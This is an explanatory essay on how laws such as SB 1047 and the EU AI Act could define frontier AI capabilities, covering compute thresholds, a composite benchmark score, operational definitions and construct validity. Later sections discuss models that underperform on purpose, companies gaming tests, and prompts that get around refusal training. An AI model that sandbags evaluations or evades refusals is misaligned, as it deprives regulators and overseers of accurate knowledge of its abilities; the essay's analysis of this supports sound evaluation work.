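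The May version of SB 1047 compared models with a fixed level of performance, so the compute needed for a model to be covered would have fallen every year. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance each year, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027. The bill would have covered the 2027 model without any official having to change a number. The sponsors chose this approach because they wanted a definition that better algorithms wouldn't make obsolete.

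*Legal Considerations* explains that the California Assembly amended the bill repeatedly after critics argued that it would stifle innovation. The final version dropped the comparison with 2024. It covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, whereas the May version had required a model to meet only one of two conditions.

At 2024 prices the cost condition made no difference, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size cost $120 million and prices fell by a fifth each year, the same run would cost $96 million a year later and the bill would no longer cover it. So the May version would have covered models trained with less compute as algorithms improved, while the final version would have exempted more large models as prices fell. From 2027 a state agency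 could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

### Models known to be safe

Anderljung and colleagues also suggest a comparison, but with the most capable models known to be safe. Regulation would cover only models that exceed these. They reason that if researchers have shown that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, we shouldn't expect a model that performs worse to have them either. Each time researchers showed that a stronger model was safe, the boundary would move up and the law would cover fewer models.

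A boundary like this has a better reason to move than one based on today's leading models, because it moves when researchers clear a model rather than when a better one comes out. In the imagined case, researchers could clear the models one by one up to the one that scores 16, but not the one that scores 20, so the boundary would stay at 16 however many better models came out. The law would still cover every dangerous model and would cover no harmless ones.

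Real models are harder to rank by capability. Anderljung and colleagues worry most about ranking them before training, when a developer knows only what will go into the model. Model A may use more compute and more data than model B, while B uses a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset, and nobody can confidently predict which will be more capable. B may be risky simply because it is different. The regulator would have to distinguish trivial differences from ones that increase the risk, using information that is hard to interpret and that companies want to keep secret. Another definition, which they quote in a footnote, counts a model as frontier AI if it is close to or above the average of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.

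Testing finished models would not remove the difficulty, because a model that is worse overall can still be better at a particular task. In the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, GPT-4o mini has a lower overall score than GPT-4o but does slightly better on hard science questions and clearly better in mathematics. Evidence that GPT-4o can't help anyone make a weapon would therefore not show that the same is true of every model with a lower overall score, since one of them might know more chemistry.

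In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) draw a parallel with how the US Food and Drug Administration approves generic drugs. A manufacturer tries to show that its product is similar enough to an approved drug to deserve a less rigorous review. This works for drugs partly because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original. Separately trained models share no weights, so a regulator would have to judge their similarity by what they can do.

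The comparison also depends on the known-safe model actually being safe, and testers can only report that they failed to bring out a dangerous ability. If someone later brought one out, the regulator would have to withdraw clearance from that model and from all the weaker models cleared by comparison with it.

### Four scores in one number

All these comparisons would be easier if we could measure capability on one scale. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to do this for the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities". Their worked example uses four benchmarks:

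- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, which has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, which has short programming tasks

They combine the four results by principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together. On a chart of two of the benchmarks, each model is a dot, with its MMLU-Pro result along the bottom and its GPQA-diamond result up the side. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is a single number that preserves most of the information in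 its two results. The arithmetic is the same for four benchmarks, where the cloud has four dimensions.

The calculation has three steps. For each benchmark, we subtract the average result of all the models and divide by the spread of the results, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate the rest. We then find the direction in which these standardised results vary most, which gives a weight for each benchmark. Finally, we multiply each model's standardised results by these weights and add up the products.

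A single number preserves more of the variation in test results when those results are more strongly correlated. For two tests with a positive correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. That is 90% if r is 0.8, but only half if the results are uncorrelated, which is no better than dropping one test. In the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the four benchmarks, the second for 18% and the third for 6%.

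They interpret the first component as general capability and write a model's position on it as:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. An average model among the 33 scores about zero, and a model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because its results are less spread out, so a given gain on it is more unusual. Once the scores are standardised, the four tests count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues say a plain average would probably give much the same picture, and they recommend one to regulators who want a measure the public can understand. Principal component analysis therefore adds little here beyond showing that equal weights are reasonable. It would matter more with an added benchmark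 that ranked the models quite differently.

The formula also measures only general capability, as Article 3(64) requires, so a regulator would still have to judge what harm someone could do with a high-scoring model.

### GPT-4o as the boundary

Hobbhahn and colleagues turn the ranking into a category by taking a reference model's score as the threshold. They use GPT-4o, which they call an arbitrary choice for illustration. It answered 73.5% of MMLU-Pro correctly, 43.9% of GPQA-diamond, 47.6% of MATH-level-5 and 90.2% of HumanEval, so the formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98. The score is 0.993 with unrounded weights, and they classify any model that scores at least 0.993 as having high-impact capabilities.

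| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
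| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score. Six would qualify if the regulator had chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, and only two if it had chosen o1-preview. The choice of reference therefore matters far more than any detail of the formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the authority that enforces the law, and advise it to set the boundary between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. This advice is reasonable if the authority already knows which models are the most advanced, but the British wording left that unclear.

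A reference model has one advantage over a numerical threshold. When a benchmark becomes too easy, the regulator can run the reference model on a harder one to find where the old boundary lies on the new test. To do this, it needs an unchanged copy of the model, but companies regularly update or withdraw their models. A regulator that used GPT-4o as its reference, for example, would depend on OpenAI to keep the same version running.

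Mistral Large misses the boundary by 0.051. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so each additional correct answer adds 3.27/198, or about 0.017, to a model's score. Mistral Large would need four more correct answers, which would match GPT-4o's total on that test. If the test had used a different 198 questions of the same difficulty, chance alone could easily have changed its result by seven correct answers. Whether Mistral had to carry out the AI Act's safety work for this model would therefore depend on luck.

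### Llama, Qwen and the 10^25 presumption

A model's score can also conflict with its classification under the compute threshold in Article 51. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but its score of 0.523 is well below GPT-4o's.

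Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.108, which is above the boundary, but it probably took much less computation to train. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a piece of text it learned from). For Llama, with 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, in line with the Austrian estimate. Qwen2.5-72B has about 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba has said that it used up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth below the threshold.

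So the compute threshold includes Llama but not Qwen, while the benchmark score includes Qwen but not Llama. The estimate of Qwen's training compute is uncertain. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Recital 111 includes compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, and an extra 29% would put Qwen over the threshold. The benchmark scores also come from a rough demonstration. But we should expect this kind of disagreement, because developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute.

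The Act allows both mistakes to be corrected. Meta could contest the presumption by pointing to its model's modest results, and the Commission could use the benchmarks to add Qwen to the class. But without an official set of benchmarks, Meta wouldn't know which results would persuade the Commission.

### Broken tests and deliberate failures

DeepSeek-R1 comes 31st out of 33, although it was one of the strongest models of its day. It is a reasoning model and kept running out of tokens, its allowance of text, before submitting an answer. It got 7% on GPQA-diamond, where blind guessing among the four options would get about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their test of this model was broken and that the table may contain other special cases.

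QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 1.5% on the same test. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview, which can't be right. That score may be one of the few missing results that were filled in by estimation. Such errors also affect the other models a little, because the averages, spreads and weights all come from the same table.

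Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. But DeepSeek-R1 shows how a company could escape regulation by setting the limit on answer length slightly too low. To prevent this, they would have the regulator prescribe exactly how to run each test, averaging three runs on most of them. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the company's own stated method, that result would count.

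They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would take them as a sign of a poor model. This incentive seems less reliable, since a company could report a low score to the regulator and advertise a much higher one that it got with a different setup.

To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and 19 of the 33 models would stop there. The next stage requires 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a model stops if it misses either figure or only if it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B, with 35.9% and 45.2%, would stop on the first reading and continue on the second. Its classification is the same either way because it falls below the final boundary, but similar wording in a regulation could cause long legal disputes.

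### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by altering the data and measuring how much the ranking changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of models in two rankings (528 pairs for the 33 models). It equals 1 if every pair is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed.

When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the results, tau was 0.966, meaning that about nine pairs swapped. With a standard deviation of 5 points it was 0.913, or about 23 pairs, and for 10 points their report gives two figures, 0.72 and 0.82. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.93 when they left out any one benchmark, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when they left out two. Removing 20 models at random and calculating the weights from the other 13 made little difference, with tau averaging 0.978. They conclude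 that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they also call the analysis preliminary.

These figures suggest that the ranking as a whole is reliable, but whether a law covers a model depends only on which side of the boundary the model is on. Most of the 528 pairs contain two models of such different ability that small errors could never swap them. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each of the four benchmarks produce an error of about 0.13 in the final score, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and the boundary. Errors of this size would lift Mistral Large over a boundary fixed at 0.993 about one time in three.

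When a boundary is set in test scores, the same model can fall above it on one day and below it on another. A boundary set in training operations avoids this problem, because a developer who counts the operations twice in the same way will get the same total. Any numerical boundary will have models just on either side of it, but that alone is not an objection.

### Updates every six months

The formula can't reliably separate the best models once they approach the maximum score on every benchmark. A model with 95% on every benchmark would score 4.39, so all better models would fall between 4.39 and the maximum of 4.90. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated, and want to replace it, once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. If that happened on all four benchmarks, the top three models' scores would differ by at most 0.10, which is less than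 the error from one poor test run.

They already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached this stage. GPQA-diamond was still hard for the models in their table, which scored at most 71.7%, but Google reported 91.9% for its Gemini 3 Pro that November. They therefore recommend revising the benchmarks, the boundary and the testing instructions every six months, with help from a group of experts, and keeping the policy flexible enough to switch to a better method.

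Each time the boundary rises, some models will lose their status. This has been presented as a natural consequence of a definition that refers to the most advanced models, which is probably a correct reading of Article 3(64). It is also a flaw in every moving comparison, because models can leave the class without becoming any safer. If regulators had moved the reference from GPT-4o to o1-preview, seven models would have left this way.

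Six months is very fast for a government. US agencies often take years to change a rule. The Food and Drug Administration takes 3.5 years on average, according to an internal estimate that Van Arsdale and Frazier cite. Agencies can't avoid this delay by adopting an outside body's list of benchmarks together with its future revisions, because a federal regulation has to specify which version of a standard it uses. But Congress can adopt future versions in a statute, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a handbook of medicines.

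In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds and supplement benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so by delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. If they took the full six months over a revision, it would come into force just as the next one was due.

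The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, still has the 10^25 figure and names no benchmark. No delegated act adding one seems to have appeared by December. The Commission also hadn't requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author has since updated. The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues remains advice from outside experts and, according to its cover pages, doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

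Enforcement has nevertheless begun. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests to companies on August 24, 2026. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may well have high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64) if it performs as well as the leading models, but the company that makes it has no official score to compare it with.

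## Defining a capability as success on a set of tasks

If regulators chose an official test, the company could look up its model's score. A legislature could then drop the comparison with leading models and adopt an operational definition, under which a model has a dangerous hacking capability if and only if it solves at least 30 of 40 named challenges.

### Bridgman and the measuring rod

The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who studied matter under very high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges broke down, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure. He also admired Einstein for asking what an observer would have to do to find out whether two distant events were simultaneous.

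Bridgman (1927) concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The length of a house, for example, is the number of times we can lay a measuring rod end to end along it. Newton wrote about an absolute time that flows evenly whatever else happens. Bridgman called it meaningless because nobody can describe a way to measure it.

Defining a capability by tasks appeals to people who write rules because two experts who disagree about whether a model is good at hacking can still agree on how many challenges it solved. An outsider can repeat the count, and a company that dislikes the result can only dispute whether the testers followed the procedure. If OpenAI had defined its High level as passing its three thresholds, it would have known at once that GPT-5.3-Codex was High.

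Some AI researchers use definitions of this kind today. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Similarly, it uses "shutdown avoidance" as a label for outputs that a scoring rule identifies, without making any claim about what the model wants.

### One test, one concept

Defining a capability by a test causes a problem when someone writes a second test, because the second test strictly defines a second concept. Surveyors, for example, measure large plots of land with angles and beams of light because a rod would take too long. Bridgman accepted that this "optical" length is a different concept from length measured with a rod, and that strictly it should have a different name. We can still use one word for both because the two methods give the same results, within experimental error,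 wherever we can use both.

By the same reasoning, two hacking tests define two different capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench but solved nothing in CyScenarioBench. A strict follower of Bridgman would conclude that the model has the capability CVE-Bench defines and lacks the one CyScenarioBench defines. Most people would say these results conflict, but on this view they can't, because the tests measure different things.

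If each test procedure defines its own capability, the number of capabilities also grows quickly, because small details of procedure matter a great deal when testing AI models. If testers can choose among three time limits, two sets of tools and five prompts, one benchmark provides 30 procedures and so defines 30 capabilities. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that defining concepts by procedure, as Bridgman did, would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account of the world.

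Defining a capability by a test also means that the test can't be a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with stressing that a measuring procedure is automatically valid if it defines the concept. Hobbhahn and colleagues said that their test of DeepSeek-R1 was broken because the model ran out of tokens before it could answer. On a strict operational definition they would have been wrong, because the model's 7% score on the science questions would have been its scientific ability. They could call the test broken only because they had some idea of scientific ability that didn't come from the test.

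Bridgman backed away from the strict version. In 1938, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he wrote that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists had taken up his idea more enthusiastically than physicists had, but by the 1950s many treated operational definitions as provisional tools that didn't give a concept's full meaning.

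*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a milder version of this definition, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. The paper warns against treating a benchmark's name as the name of an ability, because a single knowledge benchmark may mix recall, common sense and multi-step reasoning. This is an improvement, but deciding which items are similar, and in what respect, requires some prior idea of the ability.

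### The burnt match

A capability is a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, and a model can have the ability to hack while nobody is using it. An operational definition of a capability D must therefore be conditional. The obvious wording is that "x has D" means "if x takes the test, x passes".

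In elementary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If a model has never taken the test and never will, "x takes the test" is false, so "if x takes the test, x passes" is true, and by the definition the model has D. For example, if D is a dangerous hacking capability, a spam filter that its owner deleted without testing would have D.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this problem in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37). Suppose we define "soluble in water" as "whenever x is put into water, x dissolves". Carnap's example is a wooden match that burnt up completely without ever being put in water. Nobody can test it now, but the definition makes it soluble because it was never in water without dissolving.

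We could instead define a thing as soluble if somebody has put it in water and it dissolved, but then a sugar lump that burned before anyone put it in water would not count as soluble. Carnap says neither definition is what a scientist intends, because each treats all untested things alike.

His repair is to stop short of a full definition. He states only that if x is put into water at any time, then x is soluble exactly when it dissolves at that time. For models, this becomes "if x takes the test, then x has D exactly when x passes". Writing T(x, t) for "x takes the test at time t" and P(x, t) for "x passes at time t", the rule for every x and t is:

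T(x, t) → (D(x) ↔ P(x, t))

Carnap calls this a reduction sentence. The burnt match was never put in water, so the sentence doesn't settle whether it was soluble. If 50 of 1,000 models took a test and 10 passed, the three wordings would give very different results.

| Wording | Have D | Lack D | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If x takes the test, x passes" | 960 | 40 | 0 |
| "x takes the test and passes" | 10 | 990 | 0 |
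| Carnap's reduction sentence | 10 | 40 | 950 |

The repair removes the absurd verdicts but leaves 950 models with no verdict. Carnap thought this suited science, where researchers like to leave a question open until they learn more. They can then settle more cases by adding laws. For example, if two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, the match wasn't soluble, because other pieces of wood don't dissolve. A similar law for AI might be that exact copies of a model either all have D or all lack it. If 200 of the 950 models are copies of tested ones, this law leaves 750 undetermined.

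Reduction sentences for the same term can also conflict. Carnap points out that we can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by how far it moves a magnetic needle or by how much silver it separates from a solution. Each method can have its own reduction sentence, but together the sentences imply that the methods agree, which is a claim about the world. Similarly, if two hacking tests each settle whether a model has D, their reduction sentences imply that no model will pass one and fail the other. If a model does, we have to give up at least one of the sentences, but nothing in them shows which.

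Even one test can cause this problem if its results vary. If a model passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the reduction sentence implies that it both has D and lacks it. Such results are common because a language model's output is usually partly random. A borderline model would pass on some days and fail on others even if a tester required at least eight successes in ten runs.

A more natural way to close the gap is to say that a model has D if it *would* pass the test, whether or not it ever takes it. The match wasn't soluble, even if nobody ever wet it, because it would not have dissolved. This is surely closer to what we mean by a capability, but it loses much of the appeal of operational definitions, because nobody can observe what an untested model would have done. We have to infer it from other evidence.

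### Succeeding if it tried

What a model would do on a test still doesn't quite define its capabilities, because a capable model might not try. In 2024 the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Researchers have begun to adopt this proposal, for example in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

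Harding and Sharadin argue that benchmarks can't be part of the definition of a capability, because most abilities don't have one. For example, nobody has written a benchmark for organising a particular person's calendar, and there may never be a good one for writing beautiful poetry.

They work out what the definition needs by imagining a man called Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so the definition must require reliable success. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. If he gets every vase right because he has memorised which label goes with each one, he has shown that he can recognise those vases but not that he can detect forgeries.

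The word "tried" is meant to deal with cases like the memorised labels. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X. This doesn't assume that the model has a will. They suggest checking whether the output changes when we change the input in a way that matters for X, and stays the same when we change it in a way that doesn't.

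Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. Now suppose the user began by telling the model to answer 57 to every question. The answer is still correct, but it will stay at 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, so the model wasn't trying to add. A model can also try to add and get the sum wrong.

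To evaluate a model, the tester gives it many tasks under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, and throws away every output that wasn't an attempt. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions.

Counting only the tasks a model attempts can give a very different result from an ordinary benchmark score. If a model attempts only 10 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 9, its benchmark score is 9%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin caution that the evidence is weaker when the model makes few attempts. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be as low as 56%, even assuming the model didn't pick the 10 easiest tasks.

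Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the check for trying has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. Researchers also can't always tell from behaviour which of two explanations is better, and may then have to look at the computations inside the model.

### Models that refuse

Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses every task on a hacking benchmark scores zero, so under a simple operational definition it can't hack. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals, because they argue that this training mostly leaves a model's abilities intact and changes how often it tries to use them. The training alters the model only slightly, a little more training can undo it, and cleverly worded prompts can get around it.

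This verdict is clearly better for a rule about danger, because a criminal who finds such a prompt can use the model to hack. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways. More of a capability always improves performance, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a model that refuses too few requests helps criminals, while one that refuses too many is useless to the people who defend against them.

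The account has a problem if refusal training works so well that no prompt gets the model to try. The tester would then discard every output, and "the model succeeds whenever it tries" would be true only because the model never tries, just as the burnt match counted as soluble because it never got wet.

Switching to "would succeed if it tried" doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone terrified of snakes might easily pick one up if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try, and many of us would say that she can't do it. This is a version of the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, which Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, calls famous and powerful. Harding and Sharadin admit that it is a problem for them and suggest requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success if tried. An action is available to the extent that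 the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Under this amendment, a model that always refuses has no such action, so it lacks the ability.

That seems right for a model that people can reach only through its developer's website, but less so for one that anybody can download and train further. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained version as a different model, though they say that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original already had it. A legislator worried about downloads should probably ask how much work it takes to turn the original into a dangerous model, whichever of the two we say has the ability.

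### Models that underperform on purpose

A model can also fail without openly refusing. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3 Sonnet often said it couldn't draw pictures with text characters when it could. Such a denial is easy to handle because the model didn't attempt the drawing. A model that appears to do the task but gets it wrong on purpose is harder to handle, since a simple operational definition classifies it as harmless.

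Suppose a model always answers one less than the correct sum. It gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, and it still gives 56 for "23 plus 34". Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so it passes the check for trying to add. The tester would therefore keep its answers, mark them all wrong and conclude that it can't add, although it must be able to add in order to miss by exactly one each time.

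The full definition does better than the check, because "the model gives one less than the sum" explains these answers better than "the model is trying to add". The tester should therefore discard these answers and look for conditions in which the model is actually trying to add.

Some models that underperform on purpose can be detected from their scores. On 40 questions with four options each, blind guessing gets about 10 right, and the chance of getting none right is 0.75^40, or about one in 100,000. A model that gets none right almost certainly knows many of the answers. But a model that aimed for 10 would look just like one that was guessing. Such a model has the ability on Harding and Sharadin's account, which is correct, but a tester who saw only its answers could not tell.

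### Models that need tools

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that does better at arithmetic when it has a calculator, although the underlying model hasn't changed. Whether the model can now multiply twelve-digit numbers depends on whether we count the calculator as part of it.

Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. This network takes in a piece of text and scores every possible next piece. They treat prompts, filters and tools as conditions in which the network operates. They say that this choice is largely a convention, and that we should treat the network and its surrounding software together as a new model when that software becomes especially complex.

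Taken literally, this definition overstates what the model with the calculator can do. It counts the model as able to multiply because the model reliably gets the right product in at least one set of conditions, even though the calculator does the multiplying. Giving the same tools to a much weaker model can help show how much they contribute. If the first model solves 5% of hacking tasks alone and 80% with a set of tools, while the weak model solves 75% with the same tools, the tools account for most of the first model's success.

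Harding and Sharadin hold that if a filter blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it, the model keeps its general ability but can't exercise it in that product. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model may be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create malware by using it. What the programmers can do matters more for a law meant to prevent attacks, so the law should specify which tools the testers must supply.

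### Tests as evidence

Instead of defining a capability by a set of tasks, we can describe it independently and treat success on the tasks as fallible evidence of it. Doctors treat a positive blood test this way, as evidence of a disease rather than as the definition of having it.

In the 1950s, psychologists had many tests of traits, such as anxiety, that nobody could observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to check whether such a test measures what it is meant to measure, a property they called construct validity. No perfect measure of anxiety exists to check a new test against, so researchers have to use a theory of how anxiety relates to other things. If the theory predicts that anxious people sleep worse, and people who score high on the test do sleep worse, that is some evidence that the test measures anxiety.

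If high scorers sleep well, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the sleep study may have been badly run. A single result rarely shows which explanation is right, so researchers need many predictions of different kinds. For a hacking benchmark, they might predict that high-scoring models find more flaws in real software, and that scores don't depend on whether tasks use American or British spelling.

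This is a lot of work, and people often skip it. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Position* that AI evaluators borrow a four-level framework from social scientists, who have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. The hacking examples in this table are invented.

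| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | "Dangerous hacking ability" |
| Systematized concept: a precise statement of what to measure | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software, within a day and without expert help |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure | 40 challenges in a sealed environment, with a scoring rule |
| Measurement: the result | 36 of 40 solved |

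Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to go directly from the background concept to the instrument. The MATH and FrontierMath benchmarks are both supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but MATH was designed with "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while FrontierMath was designed around what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could be very good at one of these and poor at the other.

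Writing down exactly what to measure makes it easier to see what has gone wrong. One of their projects was to measure how much text in a system's output demeans social groups. They picked certain groups and counted phrases that, for example, compare members of a group to animals. If the list of phrases omits slurs, the fault is in the statement of what to measure, but if a bug leaves one kind of phrase out of the total, the fault is in the instrument. People in those groups can easily spot the first mistake without being able to read the code that contains the second. Similarly, a hospital's security staff could say whether "within a day" is the right condition for a hacking law, even if they couldn't judge the 40 challenges.

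If we treat tests as evidence, we can say that the test of DeepSeek-R1 was broken and that the two hacking results for GPT-5.3-Codex conflict. But then a pass alone doesn't prove that a model has the ability. Suppose that 20 of 200 models have a dangerous ability, and that 90% of the models with the ability pass a test for it, as do 20% of those without it. Then 18 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones pass, so a model that passes has a one in three chance of being dangerous. A strict follower of Bridgman, who defines the ability as passing the test, would have to say that all 54 have it.

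The disadvantage is that a company can always argue about the evidence by disputing the precise statement, the instrument or the figure of 20%, and a regulator may spend years answering. Wallach and colleagues also hold that a test valid for one purpose may not be for another, so somebody has to check it again whenever its use changes. They admit that deciding when a test is valid enough is one of the hardest parts, and ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake.

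### What a legislature may stipulate

A defender of benchmark definitions could reply that these objections rest on a misunderstanding of what laws do. A scientist who defines hacking ability is trying to describe something, but a legislature is making a rule. It can define "Class A model" as any model that solves at least 30 of the 40 challenges, and this definition can't be false, because it only states how the law will use the term. Carnap likewise calls the reduction sentence for a new term a convention, not an assertion.

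The defender can also point to a good precedent. In most American states it is a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, even for someone who is driving perfectly well. Some drivers above the limit may not be drunk, but they can't avoid conviction by proving it. The fixed limit avoids arguments about what counts as drunk, and few people want to bring those arguments back.

The defender is right that such a definition can't be false, but it can still fail to serve its purpose. People judge the legal alcohol limit by whether it keeps dangerous drivers off the road without punishing too many safe ones. If somebody sold a pill that lowered blood alcohol without making the drinker any more sober, the legal definition would still be true, but the limit would no longer keep drunk drivers who took the pill off the road.

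The Class A rule may serve its purpose badly. If it used the test from the invented case of 200 models, it would cover 36 harmless models and miss 2 dangerous ones. All 54 models it covered would be Class A by stipulation, but the stipulation wouldn't change which models are dangerous. A company could also train its model to refuse or fumble the 40 challenges, as if giving it the pill. The model would no longer be Class A, but it would be just as useful to an attacker who knew how to prompt it.

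A legislature that defines a dangerous capability as success on a test still needs to know how well the test tracks the danger. To find out, it needs a description of the danger that doesn't mention the test. The legislature then has to check the test's validity while drafting the law, rather than leaving that to the courts, which is probably better. The checking also has to continue after the law passes, because companies start preparing for a test once something depends on it.

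The label matters too. "Class A" will mislead nobody, but if the statute calls the same models "dangerous", newspapers and insurers will take the word in its ordinary sense and may assume that every other model is safe.

Finally, a legislature can't leave 950 models unclassified, as Carnap would, because a company needs to know whether it may release its model. The legislature has to choose one of the definitions he rejected. If only models that have passed the test are in Class A, a company can keep its model out by never running the test. If every untested model is also in Class A, even a spam filter is classified as capable of dangerous hacking until its owner tests it. That classification is absurd as a description, but the rule is tolerable if the test takes only an afternoon.

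## How well benchmark scores have matched the capabilities they stand for

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

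Benchmarks can also mislead when their questions are chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows problems from a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers.

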